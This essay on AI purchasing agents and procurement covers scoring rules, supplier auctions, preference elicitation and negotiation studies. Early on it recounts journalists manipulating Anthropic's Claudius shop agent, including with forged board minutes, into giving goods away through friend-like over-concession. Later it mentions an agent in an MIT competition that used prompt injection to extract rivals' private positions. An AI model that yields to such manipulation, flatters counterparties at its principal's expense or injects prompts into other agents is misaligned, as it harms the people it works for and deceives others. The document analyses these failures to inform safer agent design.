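Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, in which the shop had far fewer loss-making weeks. Anthropic gave Claudius an AI boss called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the boss approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times with its research tools before quoting a price seems to have helped more. Purchasing agents could similarly be required to check prices at other shops before accepting an offer.

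Anthropic then let the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom try the shop for three weeks in late 2025. Joanna Stern's report, which To Vima republished, describes how nearly 70 journalists tried to get things for free. One took more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine. Another accused it of breaking a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius then cut every price to zero. It also agreed to buy a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and finished with a loss of more than $1,000.

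That version ran on Sonnet 3.7. The newsroom then tried the newer version with Seymour Cash in charge, which held out until a journalist produced fake minutes of a board meeting that suspended Cash's authority. Both agents accepted the minutes, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the model had too much to keep track of after the long conversations, and said that it had fewer safeguards than the Claude models customers use.

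Claudius's customers were delighted with it, and Stern writes that morale soared as profits collapsed. A survey of those customers would have rated the agent highly even though its principal lost money. Anthropic blames many of the failures on training that makes models helpful, which led Claudius to act like a friend who wants to be nice. A purchasing agent with the same habit could know what its principal would pay and still concede too much to a friendly seller.

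These were early models, and the journalists were unusually determined. Andon Labs has since moved on to AI-run stores and cafes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Still, online sellers have more to gain than a free PlayStation, and they can try the same trick on thousands of agents.

### Field trials in shops

The largest experiments with real shoppers have tested AI that works for the seller. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports a series of them, run at an online retail platform in 2023 to find out whether AI made selling more productive. In one, 44,614 customers with questions about a product got either an AI agent or an automatic reply saying no one was available. Another involved nearly 4.8 million customers, and the platform added AI-written product descriptions for some of them.

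*Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes a more recent trial, which ran on 100 shopping sites between May and September 2026. It randomly assigned visitors to a specially trained sales agent called Javo, a general-purpose model, a human assistant or no agent. The main outcomes were revenue per visitor and the share of shoppers who bought something. The comparison with human staff also included customer satisfaction.

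Revenue can rise while buyers do worse. If an agent steers the traveller from the $140 headphones to the $170 pair, the shop takes $30 more and the traveller is $10 worse off. The traveller might still report being satisfied, because buying the $170 pair still leaves them better off than buying nothing.

Small studies also often report high satisfaction. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), 40 people each completed two shopping tasks with a conversational assistant and rated the items they chose 4.5 out of 5 on average. But the participants made the final choices themselves, and scores so close to the maximum make it hard to tell a good assistant from a very good one.

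No published field trial appears to have randomly assigned consumers a purchasing agent and then tracked satisfaction, returns and prices paid. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes a trial that would partly fill this gap. Visitors to real shops would meet a general agent that puts the buyer first, the same agent with instructions to sell, or a trained sales model. The researchers would record returns, complaints, and how often items didn't fit the buyer's needs. Raters who didn't know which agent was which would judge how well each conversation protected the buyer. But the main outcomes would be purchases and revenue, and the raters couldn't tell from a conversation what the item was worth to the buyer.

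Return rates would add information that ratings lack. Returning an item takes time, so a shopper who does it really didn't want the item at that price. But return rates miss small mistakes, because a traveller who paid $190 for headphones worth $180 to them won't spend an hour sending them back. They also miss purchases that the agent should have made and didn't. A low return rate isn't always a good sign either, because an agent that is unsure what its principal wants may do well to buy two pairs with free returns and let the principal send one back.

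## Buying for an organisation

A firm buys most things to use in its work, so it can often calculate what they are worth rather than rely on satisfaction ratings. Suppose a call centre has 100 staff and worn-out headsets. If poor sound wastes four minutes of each person's day in repeated questions, and an hour of work costs the firm $22.50, the old headsets cost it $150 a day. A shop buying stock would start instead from how many units it expects to sell.

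The agent still has to collect the figures, and nobody at the firm has all of them. The floor manager knows roughly how many minutes the staff lose, the IT department knows which headsets work with the phones, and the finance department sets the budget.

### Turning an offer into one number

A scoring rule combines the features of an offer into a single number, so that the agent can rank suppliers. For the headsets, a simple rule is

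score = price + (cost of a day's delay × days to delivery) + (cost of a failure × expected failures)

and the lowest score wins. The weights are the kind of trade-off that conjoint analysis estimates from choices, but here the firm can calculate them. Suppose each failed headset costs the firm $100, and two suppliers make offers.

| | Fast supplier | Cheap supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Price for 100 headsets | $15,200 | $14,000 |
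| Delivery | 4 days | 10 days |
| Expected failures | 3 | 6 |
| Score if a day's delay costs $140 | $16,060 | **$16,000** |
| Score if a day's delay costs $160 | **$16,140** | $16,200 |

The choice of supplier reverses at $150 a day. Raising the floor manager's estimate from 3.75 minutes per person to 4.25 would be enough to reverse it.

If a day's delay costs $160 and the agent assumes $140, the firm loses only $60 on a $16,000 order. If a day's delay costs $500, because a new office can't open without the headsets, the same choice loses the firm $2,100. So the agent only needs to ask the floor manager whether a day's delay costs more or less than $150.

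Other scoring rules can hide the trade-off. *Scoring Auctions with Coarse Beliefs* (2024) lists several that buyers use in practice, including the price-quality ratio, which ranks offers by price divided by a quality rating. A buyer who pays $16,000 for headsets rated 8 pays $2,000 per point, so under this rule a ninth point is worth another $2,000. On a $160,000 order also rated 8, the ninth point would be worth $20,000, which makes sense only if the benefit of quality grows with the size of the order.

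Highway departments use a rule much like the one for headsets. The Oregon Department of Transportation multiplies the number of days the work will take by a daily cost to road users, then adds the contractor's price. Bajari and Lewis (2009), in *Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives*, studied more than 1,300 contracts in California, some of which used this design. On those contracts, contractors offered to finish in about 60 percent of the time the state's engineers had allowed, and they almost always kept to their bids. The winning bid was about $1.5 million higher on average, but the time saved was worth about $6.4 million to drivers. The published version of the paper puts the reduction in completion time at 30 to 40 percent.

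The daily cost in such a rule can be far larger than an ordinary late penalty. Bajari and Lewis give the example of a Silicon Valley highway with 175,000 commuters a day. If roadworks delay each commuter by an hour a day, and an hour is worth $10, the delay costs $1.75 million a day. California's standard contracts charged at most $40,000 for each day late.

### When the person who pays is not the user

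When a highway department hires a contractor, the department pays but drivers sit in the traffic. Firms have the same split between the people who pay for a purchase and the people who are affected by it. This gives people reasons to misstate how much price should matter to the purchasing agent relative to other factors, such as delay.

The floor manager wants the headsets soon and doesn't pay for them. If a day's delay costs the firm $50 but the manager tells the agent it costs $160, the agent will choose the fast supplier and the firm will lose $600. A finance officer whose bonus depends on savings has the opposite incentive and may leave delay out of the calculation.

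A budget can also lead to the wrong purchase. A $15,000 limit rules out the fast supplier, even if a day's delay costs $500 and the faster delivery would leave the firm $2,100 better off. The agent shouldn't exceed the limit, but it should tell the budget holder what the firm would gain by spending an extra $200.

The firm could also charge the $1,200 price difference to the floor manager's own budget. The manager would then have reason to request the fast supplier only if the benefits were worth the extra money. As in the BDM procedure, a careless or exaggerated answer would cost the person who gives it.

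Even when everyone is honest, a firm's records may contradict one another. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) includes a test in which an agent has to choose the cheapest supplier, counting shipping, that meets the buyer's delivery limit. A limit counts only if the buyer issued and approved it for that particular purchase and the current version of the requirements. One set of artificial records looks like this:

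| Record | Delivery limit | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's approved limit for a different purchase | 7 days | No |
| Buyer's approved limit from an earlier version | 5 days | No |
| Buyer's draft for this purchase | 18 days | No |
| Supplier's recommendation, marked "approved" | 13 days | No |
| Buyer's approved limit for this purchase | 10 days | Yes |

An agent buying the headsets under either of the first two limits would reject the cheap supplier and pay $1,200 more. If it found only the first four records, it would have no valid limit and should ask someone with the authority to approve one. That person may not be the one who requested the headsets.

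### Why a buyer may announce different weights

Once the firm sets its weights, it has to decide whether to disclose them to suppliers. Suppliers need some guidance to know whether to offer faster delivery or a lower price. In a scoring auction, the buyer announces a scoring rule and suppliers compete for the best score.

*Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (Che, 1993) showed that the best scoring rule for a buyer rewards quality less than the buyer values it. When the rule rewards quality heavily, a supplier that is good at providing it can charge more because its rivals can't match its score. A smaller reward for quality forces that supplier to compete more on price.

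Suppose both suppliers' headsets are equally reliable and each day's delay really costs the call centre $150. The cheap supplier can fill the order for $13,000 in ten days. The fast supplier can fill it in four days, and its cost is equally likely to be $13,000 or $13,600, but the call centre doesn't know which. The winner charges as much as it can without losing to its rival's best offer. The table shows the price plus the true cost of delay.

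| Announced cost of a day's delay | Total if the fast supplier's cost is $13,000 | Total if it is $13,600 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | $14,500 | $14,500 | $14,500 |
| $110 | $14,260 | $14,260 | $14,260 |
| $50 | $13,900 | $14,800 | $14,350 |

If the call centre states a weight of $150, the fast supplier always wins and charges $13,900. At $110, the fast supplier still always wins but can charge only $13,660. At $50, it sometimes loses to the cheap supplier, even though its faster delivery is worth the extra cost. The call centre does best by understating its weight somewhat, just as a traveller whose limit affects the price does best by understating the limit somewhat.

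Che's result holds only if the buyer can commit to the announced rule. In the bottom row, when the fast supplier's cost is $13,600, the cheap supplier wins and the total is $14,800. But the fast supplier would have sold at $13,600, for a total of $14,200, so the call centre would be tempted to switch. Suppliers who expected it to switch would ignore the announced weight and bid according to the true one. An agent that publishes a rule and applies it automatically might make the commitment more believable, as long as its principal can't easily overrule it.

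A tight budget is another reason to announce a lower weight. Bajari and Lewis estimate that finishing a road slightly early is fairly cheap but finishing very early is expensive, and contractors pass the cost on to the state. They calculate that fully efficient time incentives would have gained drivers $1.5 billion more than they cost contractors, compared with $359 million under the existing policy. Weaker incentives on more contracts could have produced a net gain of about $1.2 billion without raising the total cost of faster work.

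As with a price limit, the agent needs to know the firm's true weights as well as the ones it shows suppliers. The firm should work out its true weights first, because an agent that learned them from the announced rule would undervalue speed in every later purchase.

### Packages of items

Suppose the call centre needs adapters and phone software as well as headsets. The headsets may be useless without the adapters, and the software may make the adapters unnecessary, so the agent can't value a package by adding up the values of its parts.

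Each item can be in a package or out of it, so *n* items can form 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 packages, not counting the empty one. That is 7 packages for three items, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty. At one minute per package, a person would need about 17 hours to value every package that ten items can form, and about two years of non-stop work for twenty.

Most of those values never affect the decision. Hudson and Sandholm (2002), in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, tested software that asks bidders about one package at a time and stops when it can prove which division of the items has the highest total value. A firm's purchasing agent would be one of the bidders in such an auction.

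The software never asks for anything it can work out from earlier answers. It assumes that adding an item to a package never makes the package worth less, so no package can be worth more than a larger one that contains it. Suppose a rival firm would pay $100 for everything on sale, or $50 for whatever is left if the call centre takes either of two small packages. The software asks the call centre to value a larger package that contains both small ones, and the call centre answers $40. Neither small package can be worth more than that to the call centre, so either split is worth at most $90 in total, less than the rival would pay for everything. Everything should therefore go to the rival, and the software doesn't need to ask about either small package.

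Choosing questions at random from the full list barely reduced the number the software had to ask. When it asked only about packages that could still be part of the best division, it needed about 17 percent of the full list for two bidders and ten items, and this share fell as the number of items grew. Hudson and Sandholm also let bidders say which of two packages they preferred, or give rough bounds and refine them only if necessary. Both options reduced the bidders' work further, assuming a comparison takes a tenth of the effort of stating a value.

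But 17 percent of the full list is about 180 questions for each bidder, more than most people would answer. The valuations were random numbers because no real data were available. A real firm's needs have more structure, and a person can often describe that structure in a few sentences.

### Proxies that ask in ordinary language

A statement such as "We need one adapter per headset, and the software is no use without both" applies to many packages at once. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could use such statements to bid for someone. Each bidder had a proxy, a program that questions the bidder and passes bids to the auction.

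In each round, the auction provisionally divides the items and sets prices. If a bidder would prefer a different package at those prices, their proxy finds out more and submits a new bid. The traditional proxy asks which package the bidder prefers and what it is worth to them, then works out which items could be removed without lowering that value. It bids only on packages it has asked about.

The most successful language-model proxy starts by asking the bidder one open question, then estimates a value for every package the bidder hasn't mentioned. It multiplies these estimates by 0.75 to reduce the risk of bidding more than a package is worth. Huang and colleagues counted how many exchanges with each bidder the auction needed to reach 75 percent of the highest possible total value.

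| Proxy | Exchanges needed |
|---|---|
| Traditional | About 10 |
| Language model that only chooses the questions | About 10 |
| Language model that also estimates missing values | 4 |
| The same, with one open question first | 2 |

The fivefold saving comes from comparing the first and last rows. Nearly all of it depends on the model filling in values the bidder never stated, since a model that only chose the questions did no better than the traditional method. Reaching 75 percent of the possible value also leaves a quarter of it to gain. The traditional proxy was slightly faster at learning a bidder's exact valuations than a hybrid that began with the language model and later switched to traditional questions.

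The auctions were small, with six items and three bidders each, and all 27 bidders were simulated. GPT-4o mini played both the proxies and the bidders, which may have made it unusually easy for a proxy to infer what a bidder meant. Huang and colleagues also assumed that bidders answer truthfully, but a floor manager who wants the fast supplier may not answer truthfully.

Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, reduced the person's part to writing a single description. They simulated the assignment of university courses, which students also value as packages because two courses may overlap in content or clash in the timetable. Each simulated student filled in a standard form, then wrote a paragraph about what they wanted. A language model read the paragraph and answered a long series of questions about which of two timetables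 the student would prefer.

This raised the value of the students' courses by 19.3 percent compared with using the form alone. Having students answer 20 comparisons themselves raised it by 14.2 percent. The model's accuracy started at only about 71 percent, but it could answer far more questions than a student would. Soumalias and colleagues also used a training method that tolerates wrong answers. They prove that the student's true valuation still fits the training data best as long as the model is right more than half the time.

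A language model wrote the paragraphs after being given each student's exact preferences. A real manager would probably forget things, and a firm would have to combine descriptions from several people who disagree. Neither study tested either problem, and each used simulated participants or left real ones to future work.

### Walmart and Pactum

Firms have been using AI negotiators with real suppliers, though for simpler decisions than choosing among packages. About a fifth of Walmart's more than 100,000 suppliers had signed standard terms that were often not worth a human buyer's time to negotiate. In 2021 Walmart Canada tried a chatbot from Pactum, a company that automates supplier negotiations. Fortune (2021) traces the idea to Pactum's co-founder Martin Rand, who had studied negotiation at Harvard.

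Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022) describes how Walmart's staff supplied the preferences. The people responsible for each budget helped write the negotiation scenarios. Buyers added their knowledge of the market and chose the suppliers, and the legal team checked the script and the contracts.

Walmart also had to tell the chatbot exactly what it would trade. The company wanted discounts or more time to pay, and in return it could give up its right to end a contract immediately and promise 30, 60 or 90 days' notice instead. It had to specify which concessions it would make to move from paying after 10 days to paying after 15, 20, 30, 45 or 60. A scoring rule can include such terms too. If the call centre borrows at 6 percent a year, paying a $14,000 bill 25 days later is worth about $58, nearly enough to reverse the choice of supplier when a day's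 delay costs $160.

The chatbot reached agreement with 64 percent of the 89 suppliers that took part. Walmart had estimated that 20 percent would justify the cost. The company saved an average of 1.5 percent on the spending it negotiated and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. After Walmart improved the scripts and expanded to three more countries, the agreement rate rose to 68 percent and the saving to 3 percent.

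These results come partly from Walmart, since the person who led the project there co-wrote the article. The pilot had no comparison group, and Walmart chose suppliers where it saw clear room for better terms. The article also doesn't report what the longer notice periods cost Walmart, so the 1.5 percent doesn't measure surplus.

### Supplier negotiations in 2025 and 2026

*How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that by 2025 Walmart was letting AI agree terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval. Most firms keep more control. In what Revilla and Saenz call semi-autonomous systems, software can adjust prices within limits that people approve. At the shipping company Maersk, the AI got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier, and a human expert approved the final agreement.

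PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone now run AI negotiators at scale and sign binding contracts, while rules for governing the agents lag behind. It also describes a competition run by MIT researchers, with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One of the strongest agents used prompt injection to trick opponents into revealing their private negotiating positions. Such attacks are another reason to keep a firm's true weights and limits outside the model.

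Much of the evidence on savings comes only from vendors. Pactum says its customers typically cut costs by 1 to 7 percent, and that 82 percent of suppliers in one Walmart campaign preferred its software to a human negotiator. Pactum's *Indirect procurement Run autonomously* claims average savings of 11 percent when suppliers compete and 5.2 percent when there is only one. Vendors have an interest in publicising their best results, and the size of a saving depends heavily on what the firm would otherwise have paid.

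The gap between 11 and 5.2 percent is at least in the direction theory predicts. Asker and Cantillon (2010) found that scoring auctions do better for the buyer than bargaining, and often come close to the best possible method, because the buyer can make suppliers compete. A firm with several suitable suppliers may therefore gain more by having its agent run an auction than by improving the agent's bargaining skills. But competitive purchases probably differ from single-supplier ones in other ways too.

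Pactum's clients set the limits much as Walmart did. Pactum's *Capture savings* says that clients fix the rules before launch, with different limits for each region, category or business unit, and that anything outside the limits goes to a person.

### Models that know the firm's value

Even an agent with the right valuation can sign a bad contract. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over how much stock a buyer would order and what it would pay. The buyer had private information about demand, and both agents received the formulas for their profits.

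The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6 percent and the strongest in none. Ordinary software could catch these contracts by calculating the profit before the agent signs, which a payment mandate doesn't do.

Avoiding losses doesn't guarantee a good share of the gains. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, buyers got an average of 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. The level of patience set in the agents' instructions mattered even more, accounting for 90 percent of the explained variation in the split. A firm might therefore tell its agent to act more patient than the firm is, much as it might announce a lower weight on delivery. However, both agents in these negotiations knew each other's stated patience,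 and a real supplier would have no particular reason to believe what a buyer's agent stated.

*E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which has AI agents run a simulated online business for a year, suggests that agents also stop bargaining too early. On a scale where accepting a supplier's opening quote scores 0.50, the 18 models scored between 0.60 and 0.81, and none got prices down to the lowest the suppliers would accept. The agents rarely walked away from honest suppliers, as only 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations with them ended without a deal.

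The models also failed to make good use of experience. When they bought the same item from the same honest supplier again, 16 of the 18 paid more than they would have if their earlier prices had recurred in random order. The firm's own records could help. If the call centre paid $140 a headset last year, its agent should have that figure, and the reason for any discount, before it requests a new quote.
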